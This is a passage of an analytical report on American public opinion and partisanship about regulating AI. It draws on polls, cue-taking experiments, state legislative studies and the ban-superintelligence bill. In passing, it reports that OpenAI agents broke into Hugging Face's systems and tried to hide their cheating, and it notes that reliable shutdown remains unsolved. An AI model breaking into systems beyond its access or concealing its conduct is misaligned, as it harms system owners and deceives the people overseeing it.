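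The 5-point gap is within the 5.2-point margin of error, so it could be due to sampling error even on this generous assumption, which ignores the effect of weighting. The institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for the whole sample, but a simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1. If weighting has the same effect within each party, the margin on the gap rises to about 7 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from 2 points in the Republicans' favour to 12 points in the Democrats'. The institute would have needed roughly 700 people from each party to reduce that margin to 5 points.

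The institute titles its discussion of party differences "Partisan differences are negligible". The off-switch result is compatible with that, but also with a 10-point difference. Other answers make a large difference less likely. For example, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can control it. But the same people answered both questions, so if the panel happened to contain Republicans who were unusually keen on regulation, the survey would understate every one of these gaps. Verasight's separate sample is therefore better corroboration than another question from the same survey.

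Age mattered more than party. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. The formal review process had the support of 70% of white voters and 50% of Black voters. Black voters make up 23% of the Democrats in the sample and 2% of the Republicans, so near-equal party averages can hide sizeable differences among Democrats.

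It remains unclear what kind of off switch the 86% of all voters who agreed had in mind. The institute's report lists three things an off switch could control: the specialised chips that AI needs, the model itself (a company can revoke access to it), and the power, networks and buildings of data centres. Cutting the power to one company's data centre would not stop a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The report also describes reliable shutdown as a problem that researchers consider unsolved. If Congress took the word "guaranteed" literally, developers might have to stop releasing their strongest models until somebody solved that problem, and the most popular measure in the survey would work much like a pause.

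### Regulation in general, and the pace of development

Party gaps are mostly wider on regulating AI in general than on specific rules. They were between 13 and 19 points in the three autumn polls about general regulation, and 8 points or less on most of the specific rules. The exceptions include the two review questions with 12-point gaps and limits on building data centres, where the gap was even wider.

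Part of the reason may be that these general questions are also about the government of the day. A Democrat who tells USC that the government does too little to regulate AI is criticising the Trump administration, while a Republican who agrees is criticising her own side. Reuters and Ipsos began their October poll the day after Trump presented his voluntary accord with AI companies. Of the registered voters polled, 57% said that his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough or at all, as did a third of Republicans, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The word "regulation" also has a partisan history that "safety test" lacks.

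Timing is another possible explanation. Pollsters asked about most of the specific rules in June and about regulation in general in the autumn, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems and the midterm campaign had begun. Vanderbilt asked a general question in February and found slightly more support among Republicans. If it interviewed about 400 people from each party, the margin of error on the difference is around 8 points, so the parties may have been level. No pollster asked both kinds of question with the same wording in both June and the autumn, so the effects of wording and timing can't be separated.

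Independents were often the least supportive of regulation. In Navigator's poll, 56% of them wanted more regulation, a smaller share than in either party, but USC found independents and others between the two parties, at 72%. Many independents follow politics less closely, so some of the gap probably reflects indecision more than opposition. Daily AI users and people who never use AI gave USC surprisingly similar answers, with 73% and 76% saying that the government does too little.

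The parties differ even more about the pace of AI development than about regulation in general. In AP-NORC's September poll, a large majority of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. If the poll included about 900 Republicans, the margin of error on that 54% is 4 or 5 points, so the true share may not be a majority. Yet similar shares of both parties said that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, which suggests that Republicans who want AI controlled do not necessarily want it slowed.

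Polls that asked about slowing AI development found very different levels of support. Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 55% of adults told Reuters and Ipsos in September that slowing it would be a good thing. Another 13% said it would be a bad thing, and almost a third weren't sure or didn't answer. A few days later, nearly 8 in 10 told Quinnipiac University that they favoured slowing or stopping development to understand the safety risks better, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's question gave an attractive reason and combined slowing with stopping, which would raise the figure. In the same poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, and a slowdown might make that harder.

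Limiting the construction of data centres is one practical way of slowing AI, but it lacks majority support among Republicans. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of Republicans supported such limits, compared with 69% of Democrats.

### Opinion after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and expert-reviewed arguments for and against a proposal before they answer, to find out what people would recommend if they had looked into it first. This addresses a weakness of ordinary polls, in which many people first hear of a policy from the question itself. But voters rarely get such balanced information. During a campaign, they hear arguments from politicians they already like or dislike, and from one-sided advertisements. High support under the Program's method shows that a proposal can win people over after they hear both sides, but not that it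 would keep their support through a partisan campaign.

Between 27 May and 25 June 2026, the Program asked its AI questions of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, with at least 600 in each state and 400 in each district. An earlier national survey of 2,509 adults is the comparison.

| Proposal | Democrats, national | Republicans, national | Democrats, lowest and highest | Republicans, lowest and highest |
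|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules | 85% | 79% | 76–89% | 66–85% |
| A government test for new AI programs that make important decisions about people | 82% | 78% | 65–88% | 69–91% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 77% | 73% | 59–83% | 59–80% |
| An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | 70–89% | 63–85% |

Much of the width of these ranges comes from small samples. A district sample of 400 might contain 150 Republicans, whose answers would have a margin of error of at least 8 points. The highest and lowest of 39 such results will differ a good deal by chance. The low ends of the ranges are more informative. Even in the least favourable place, 59% of each party supported audits and at least 63% supported the treaty.

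The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found a similar overall result in closely contested races. It covers surveys of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026 and in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. In both surveys 81% preferred guardrails, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. Voters in these places therefore seem much like voters elsewhere on this question.

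The Program chose the policies in its 2026 series because its own earlier surveys and those of others had consistently found majority support for them in both parties. The series can show that this known agreement extends to competitive states and districts, but not how often the parties agree about AI, because it left out proposals on which they had disagreed. A pollster who chose only proposals that had previously split the parties could poll the same voters in the same way and find deep division.

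Most of the Program's questions are also about particular uses of AI. The tests and audits would apply to software used to decide insurance claims, loans and job applications, much of it far simpler than the most capable models. The agency and the treaty are closer to limits on advanced AI, though someone could support a treaty on "large-scale AI programs" without thinking of superintelligence.

Republican support in these surveys may have weakened a little. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported the government test in the summer of 2025. By February 2026, the Republican figure was 6 points lower and the Democratic figure had barely changed. Republican support for audits fell from 82% to 73%. If about a third of each sample was Republican, the margin of error on that 9-point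 fall is around 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A change in wording is a better explanation. The 2025 question said that the government could require companies to fix any problems it found, and it described the programs in slightly different terms.

### Who would enforce the rules

In a Verasight poll, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said the government should have the final say when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Only 15% of all adults would leave the decision to the company, and about a third weren't sure.

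Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. In the Program for Public Consultation's national survey, by contrast, 80% of adults favoured creating an agency. The two results are compatible, since a person can want an agency to exist and still trust outside experts more. But a bill has to put someone in charge, and support may shrink if the bill gives the job to a body that answers to the president.

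The two parties' voters agree more on whether states should regulate AI. According to the AI Policy Institute, only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would stop states from doing so. About half of each party would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law.

### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, or the reverse. In 2021, 31% of Democrats and a higher share of Republicans were more concerned than excited. By 2023, the figures were 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In June 2025, the parties were nearly even, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

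Pew uses a probability sample and interviewed 5,023 adults in 2025, so this is stronger evidence about party than most AI polls provide. The parties drew level because Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less. Trump's return to office and his support for the industry fit the decline in Republican concern, but concern among Democrats began rising well before that. The question is about AI in daily life, and a person could worry about chatbots in schools without having a view on the most powerful models.

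Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI, but Democrats, who now tend to want more regulation, had less confidence in the government to regulate it. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

Since then, Democrats have probably become the more worried party. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a difference that chance could only just explain. In October, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans told Navigator they were more anxious than hopeful.

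The institute's older polling suggests that the change has affected some policies and not others. In its survey of 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025, around Trump's inauguration, 74% of each party supported safety mandates and a system of approval before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Mandatory testing had almost the same support in June 2026, again with no gap between the parties. When asked to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation at all, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose the ban in January 2025. On a similar question in June 2026, support for a ban was 8 points higher among Republicans and 26 points higher among Democrats.

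## Where the parties' voters differ, and how leaders' cues could widen the gap

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers about safety tests and off switches, but they differ on questions that involve China, foreign governments or the people now in charge of AI. Most of these gaps are between 12 and 24 points, so party leaders could still widen them considerably by taking clear, opposing positions.

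### The race with China

In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey of 3,488 adults. 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it mattered little or not at all. The gap was wider by age than by party, with 56% of adults aged 65 and over calling it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

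Most Americans do not think the United States leads in developing AI. In the same survey, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Even among Republicans, 30% put China ahead and 17% put the United States ahead. President Trump's case against slowing down depends partly on keeping an American lead, but many of his own voters do not think there is one. Some of them may take his argument as a reason to catch up with China.

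Pollsters have asked in several ways whether voters would accept a disadvantage in the AI race. Time reported that in June 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be first. The question described caution as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it and still feel they were standing up to China.

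In April 2026, the polling company Change Research described the downside of stricter rules more plainly in a survey of 2,702 registered voters. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them chose the rules than rejected them. In March 2025, a majority in each party had preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Republican support may have slipped between the two surveys, or the mention of China may have put some Republicans off.

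In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly likely to put a high priority on staying ahead.

Competition with China seems to matter more as an objection to a particular limit on AI than as a goal in itself. In a September AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was highly important for the government's AI policy to pursue competition with China, the lowest share for any of the six aims that Ortutay and Sanders listed. About 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. But voters seldom face those two aims separately in a campaign, where opponents of a pause will say that it would let China take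 the lead.

### Other governments, and the people in charge

In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, while about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. The parties were closer on whether regulation should put the public interest before innovation, which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored.

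Three months before the Fox poll, the Program for Public Consultation found that 78% of Republicans favoured an international treaty on large-scale AI. Its respondents had read a briefing and could approve the treaty without giving anything up. Fox asked people to choose between coordination and independence, a word that appeals to many Republicans. Both results are probably genuine, and together they point to a problem for anyone proposing a pause. A pause that binds only American developers could let China overtake them, but binding China too requires the kind of coordination that most Republicans rejected in the Fox poll.

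Voters in both parties also doubt China, the likely partner in an agreement to limit AI. In March 2025, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI properly, according to Anderson and Bishop. Voters were divided on the European Union, which 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted to do so.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the American government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). The centre also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The centre called this relatively little polarisation because the 65-point gap was the smallest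 of the eight, compared with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

That reading is fair as a comparison between issues, but a 65-point gap is still much larger than the gaps of 8 points or less on most specific safety rules. When a question names two leaders, most partisans already prefer one of them to handle AI.

Democrats now trust the government less than Republicans do, a reversal that came with the change of president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026.

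| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more distrustful of the government than Democrats, and by 2026 they were 13 points less distrustful. Overall distrust rose only 5 points, from 62% to 67%. As with the general questions about regulation, much of the change within each party was probably a reaction to who was in office rather than to AI.

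### Divisions among Republicans

Few published polls on AI separate the most committed supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from other Republicans. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) does so for views on AI data centres. Among the strongest MAGA supporters, 25% would support an AI data centre in their local community and 42% would oppose it, compared with 18% and 52% among all Republicans.

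Trump's closest followers are therefore somewhat nearer to his position than other Republicans are, but they still oppose a local data centre by 17 points. The contrast with other Republicans is tentative because the poll interviewed only 1,000 people. If 150 of them were strong MAGA supporters, the margin of error on the 25% would be about 7 points. Opposing a local data centre is also different from wanting to limit the most capable models.

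There is a wider gap between Republicans' approval of Trump and their approval of his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Most of the rest (42%) weren't sure about his AI policy, while 18% disapproved of it, fewer than disapproved of him overall. Democrats were far more settled, with 86% disapproving.

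Republican officeholders who want limits could take some comfort from this, because opposing Trump's AI policy would not offend a majority of their voters. But the 42% who haven't made up their minds could also move towards him. They like the president and don't yet have a firm view of his AI policy, which is roughly when voters are easiest for a leader to persuade.

### How an issue acquires party lines

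Political scientists use "sorting" to mean the process by which a party's supporters come to share its position on an issue. Matthew Levendusky gave a well-known account of it in his 2009 book *The Partisan Sort*. Sorting usually happens in four steps.

1. Leaders of the two parties take opposed positions, clearly enough for a listener to tell which belongs to which party.
2. Supporters who follow politics closely notice the difference.
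3. Many of them adopt their own side's position, because they trust its leaders, want to be loyal or keep hearing its arguments. A few change party instead.
4. Less attentive supporters pick up the position from friends, sympathetic media and campaigns, until holding it seems a normal part of being a Democrat or a Republican.

The gap between the parties' voters could start to widen with a party cue, a signal that shows a party's supporters which side of an issue is theirs. The cue can be a speech, a vote or simply the name of a bill's sponsor.

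National polls can fail to show a widening gap between the parties' voters. Suppose that the parties are equal in size and 70% of each supports licensing for advanced AI. If support then falls to 55% among Republicans and rises to 85% among Democrats, the national total is still 70%. But a Republican legislator who favors licensing would have only a narrow majority of her voters behind her, instead of a comfortable one.

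Republican voters can still find prominent figures on the right giving conflicting cues on AI. Trump strongly favours rapid development, and Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) describes his views as the effective orthodoxy of his party. The same article notes that Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri were warning about AI.

The second step has not gone far either. In the September poll, 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation before safety in AI, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Asked for their own priority, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety, so at least 45% of Republicans want safety first without believing that Trump does. Those who think he puts safety first see no conflict between his priority and their own wish for safety. They may be right about his intentions, or they may assume that a president they like agrees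 with them. Either way, his actual position has not yet led them to change their own.

### How far a cue can move opinion

Trump is unusually useful for measuring the effect of leaders' cues because he has taken both sides of many issues, so researchers can truthfully tell one group that he supports a policy and another that he opposes it. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, political scientists at Brigham Young University, did this with 1,300 Americans. Before giving their own view, some read that Trump had said he supported raising the minimum wage to more than $10 an hour, while a control group read nothing about him. BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* reports that many people moved towards whichever position the question attributed to Trump. Those who moved most included strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew less about politics.

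That last finding is compatible with the idea that attentive supporters move first, because the researchers showed everyone the cue directly. In ordinary life, people who ignore politics often don't hear what their leaders think, so they can't follow it until the message reaches them some other way.

Barber and Pope repeated the experiment with 978 people and 20 issues around the 2018 midterm elections (*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, 2023). They first asked how much each person cared about each issue, then asked for their positions a few weeks later, randomly adding a liberal statement by Trump, a conservative one or none. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table gives the average shift among Republicans, with the 95% range of uncertainty.

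| Position attributed to Trump | Republicans who cared "not at all" about the issue | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.32 towards the liberal side (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.22 towards the liberal side (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Conservative | 0.06 towards the conservative side (from 0.20 that way to 0.08 the other way) | 0.18 towards the conservative side (0.10 to 0.27) |

A shift of 0.22 would result if 11 in every 100 Republicans switched from opposing a policy to supporting it. The ranges overlap a lot, so the effect of caring about an issue is less certain than the effect of the cue.

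Opposition to federal regulation is the more traditional Republican position, so a statement by Trump against AI limits would resemble the conservative cues. The shift of 0.18 would correspond to 9 in every 100 Republicans moving from support to opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's June figures, a shift of that size would reduce Republican support for mandatory safety tests from 72% to 63%, and their preference for a temporary ban over no regulation from 56% to 47%. One sentence from Trump could then bring Republican support for the ban below half, while a majority would still support the tests. If people moved only from support to "don't know", the same shift would mean a larger fall in support.

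The arithmetic gives only a rough estimate, which could be too low or too high. It could be too low because Republicans already held conservative views on many of the issues in the experiment, so a conservative cue could not shift them much. Most Republicans now support AI limits, so their views could shift much further, and a campaign would repeat the message for months. The estimate could be too high because respondents in the experiment heard one unopposed sentence, whereas Republicans hear conflicting messages about AI from within their party. Barber and Pope cite 2020 research by Agadjanian in which such conflicting messages weakened a party's cues.

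Party cues also have less effect when people encounter them in news articles. The political scientist Rasmus Skytte prepared versions of 70 real articles about policy proposals with and without the party cues. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. People who read a full article also learn what the proposal would do, and they may stop paying attention before a senator is mentioned.

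Leaders can also turn the other party's voters against a policy. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed a set of experiments and found that a party's endorsement raised support for a policy among its own supporters and lowered it among its opponents. Climate change may be a national example. Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that messages from Democratic leaders provoked a backlash. If they are right, prominent Democrats could reduce Republican support for AI limits by making limits their cause, even if Republican leaders never attacked the idea. Two progressives already sponsor the best-known bill to ban superintelligence.

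It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue that on international issues the effect of leaders' messages depends on how opinion was already distributed, so results for one issue may not hold for another. An experiment could test this directly by attributing the same AI policy to Trump for some respondents and to Democrats for others. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

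Some studies come close to testing whether leaders' cues change voters' views on AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) varied whether respondents read about Democratic or Republican candidates using AI to deceive voters, so it linked a party to misconduct rather than to a policy. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, randomly assigned a party and an AI policy to imaginary candidates, but measured willingness to vote for the candidates, not support for the policies. They also asked respondents to react to statements by well-known people, with the names removed. Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man won 44% agreement, compared with 32% for a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen that praised AI as perhaps civilisation's best creation. Showing the same passages to another group with the names attached would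 have measured how much knowing the speaker changed agreement.

Wang (2026) registered the third study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment with 600 to 800 people planned for autumn 2026. Some participants would think about their economic group and others about their cultural group before answering questions about AI policy. The experiment could show whether AI divides people by class or by culture, but it does not test cues from party leaders.

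### Four ways a bill can become partisan

Legislators can make AI a partisan issue without waiting for a president to do so. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this happened in American states before ChatGPT. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four sets of debates over AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022. They propose four triggers that can make a new issue partisan.

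| Possible trigger | Where the parties tended to agree | Where they tended to divide |
|---|---|---|
| How supporters define the problem | Nobody can see how the software reaches its decisions | The software worsens racial bias |
| Which policy tool they choose | Telling people about AI and asking for their consent | Formal regulation and a larger government role |
| Who takes part in the debate | Academic experts | Industry on one side and civil-rights groups on the other |
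| Which policy field the bill falls into | Planning for natural disasters | Consumer protection |

An Idaho bill illustrates the first trigger. In 2019, legislators there considered rules for software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters at first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that the problem existed. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators reached agreement by weakening the bill. They dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

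In Illinois, the parties' agreement on regulating AI in hiring weakened when the policy tool changed. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. The amendment had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, partly because of the burden on small businesses.

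Two Colorado debates illustrate the third trigger. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it. The researchers suggest that the academics' support helped. But the second bill restricted police and schools instead of private businesses, which could equally explain why more Republicans supported it. Because the study's four cases differ in several ways at once, it can't isolate the effect of any one trigger.

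The researchers coin the phrase "subsystem shopping" for the fourth trigger. AI touches so many policy fields that a bill's supporters can choose the one where the bill will meet the least resistance. For example, they can send a rule about bioweapons to a national security committee rather than to one that has spent years fighting over discrimination.

Like polls of voters, the survey found early agreement on broad aims. Among the legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about means, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less willing to expand the government's expertise in AI. These percentages are imprecise because only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and roughly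 43 of those were Democrats. The laws also concerned particular uses of AI, not the most capable models.

The four triggers give mixed evidence on whether limits on advanced AI will divide the parties. Loss of control over a powerful model is a new problem that neither party is identified with, which should make a partisan split less likely. Licensing and a new federal agency should make one more likely, because they are the kind of formal regulation that divided the legislators. Republican voters are so far more open to such regulation than the legislators were, since most support both mandatory tests and a new agency. Elected representatives may therefore divide over a strict bill before their voters do.

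### Whether sorting has begun

The clearest signs of partisan sorting are in attitudes to AI companies. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that, in an annual survey by the Harris Poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Similarly, Pew found that distrust of AI companies fell by 7 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats. These shifts are harder to explain than the change in trust in the government, because the government changed hands in 2025 and the companies did not, although the companies' leaders did become visibly closer to Trump.

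Anthropic is an exception. Its reputation differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats, even though it angered the Trump administration early in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If partisans simply followed the president, its reputation should have fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats. Many people may not have heard about the dispute, or it may have mattered less to them than their experience of the product.

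A daily survey dates the change in general attitudes more precisely. Since April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 people a day, from an opt-in panel, how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones (2024) reports in *Support for AI Development* that Republican support has been above Democratic support since December 2024. The latest version covers 8,551 respondents up to May 2026. Average support in the whole sample fell from 0.99 to 0.46 on a scale from −3 to 3, so support may have fallen in both parties, but more among Democrats.

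In December 2024, Trump had been elected but had not taken office, so his administration had no AI policy for anyone to follow. Jones suggests another explanation, that people's support for a powerful technology depends on how much power their party has in Washington. Democrats might then become less hostile to AI after taking control of Congress in January 2027, and the parties could switch positions again under a Democratic president. If party cues explain the gap instead, it would last as long as the leaders' positions did.

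Republican opinion on regulation has moved differently. The share of Republicans who said the government does too little to regulate AI was 53% in the Annenberg survey and 68% in the University of Southern California's October poll, a larger rise than among Democrats. The pollsters and probably the exact wording differed, but both surveys used probability samples. A 15-point rise among Republicans is hard to reconcile with a party lining up behind a president who favours voluntary agreements. The party gap can also widen while Republican support for limits grows, as happened with a temporary ban, where support grew faster among Democrats.

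The Institute for Family Studies survey that Toscano and Stone describe appears to offer stronger evidence of Republican independence. It reached almost 6,200 Americans, with extra interviews in five Republican-voting states and in Michigan. Respondents were told that a Democratic or Republican candidate supported one of three policies, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump's voters, like Harris's, favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children.

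Republican-aligned voters in the 17 states where Trump did best turned against Republican candidates who supported a federal law stopping states from regulating AI, while those in the states where he did worst favoured such candidates. The institute, which had campaigned against such a law, summarised the survey under the title *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. The title overstates the results, because Toscano and Stone found at most a very small penalty among Republicans in those 17 states for candidates who wanted faster permits for data-centre power plants.

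Partisanship could also explain the difference between states. A federal law that overrides the states would take power from Republican legislatures in Tennessee and from Democratic ones in California, so a loyal Republican might well oppose it in Tennessee and welcome it in California. If these voters answered for that reason, they were choosing which party's officials should write the rules, and we can learn little from their answers about how strict they want the rules to be.

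## What political leaders and public figures have said, signed and voted for

Between July 2025 and September 2026, American politicians and public figures took four main steps on limiting AI: a Senate vote, two declarations and a bill. Prominent people on the left and the right backed the vote and the declarations. Only the bill would itself limit advanced AI, and its two known sponsors are progressives.

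### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". An open letter opposing the moratorium was signed by 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

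Under the Senate version of the moratorium, a state that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Many people saw the moratorium as a victory for AI companies, which had feared that state rules would slow them down. But state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

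The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. That count is a poor guide to how many senators favour limits on advanced AI, because those who voted for removal agreed only to leave the states free to regulate AI. Some probably wanted strict rules for developers, while others simply disliked Congress overriding their states. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

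Agreement between the parties looked weaker once Trump acted on his own. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Nine Democrats, one independent and no Republicans cosponsored a Senate bill to deny the order funding, according to AIP's *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025). Republicans who had protected state laws in July did not join this effort to defend them. However, declining to cosponsor a bill is weaker evidence than voting against it, and senators seldom join the other party's bills against their own president.

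### The two declarations

The Future of Life Institute organised both declarations. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how to determine whether scientists agree.

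Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Steve Bannon signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates.

The institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. Participants wrote it in several workshops and ratified it at a gathering in New Orleans. The institute counts 33 principles, while AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels telling people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. These measures would affect ordinary chatbots as well as the most capable models.

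The declaration's supporters on the left included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. Supporters on the right included Bannon, Beck and the Institute for Family Studies. The Congress of Christian Leaders joined as an organisation, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed it as an individual.

Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio had also signed the earlier statement, so some of the support on the second list was not new. The second list did add unions and faith groups, whose leaders answer to their members. None of the 11 people the institute named in its announcement held elected office, though it also counted more than 100 other endorsers.

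Opposition came mainly from the White House and Silicon Valley. Major figures in both have described the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and give ground to China, AFP reported.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, apply the ban to any AI system that meets either of two tests:

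- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

The word "matches" makes the ban much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence would suggest. In their announcement of 3 September, the sponsors had described systems that surpass human intelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. If it does, the ban could cover a product already on sale.

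The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so a strict regulator might find some of these characteristics in existing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. How much of today's AI could stay on the market would depend heavily on how officials and courts interpreted the definitions.

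Licensing would replace the pause for advanced systems that fall outside the ban. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, developers would submit plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before releasing the model. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

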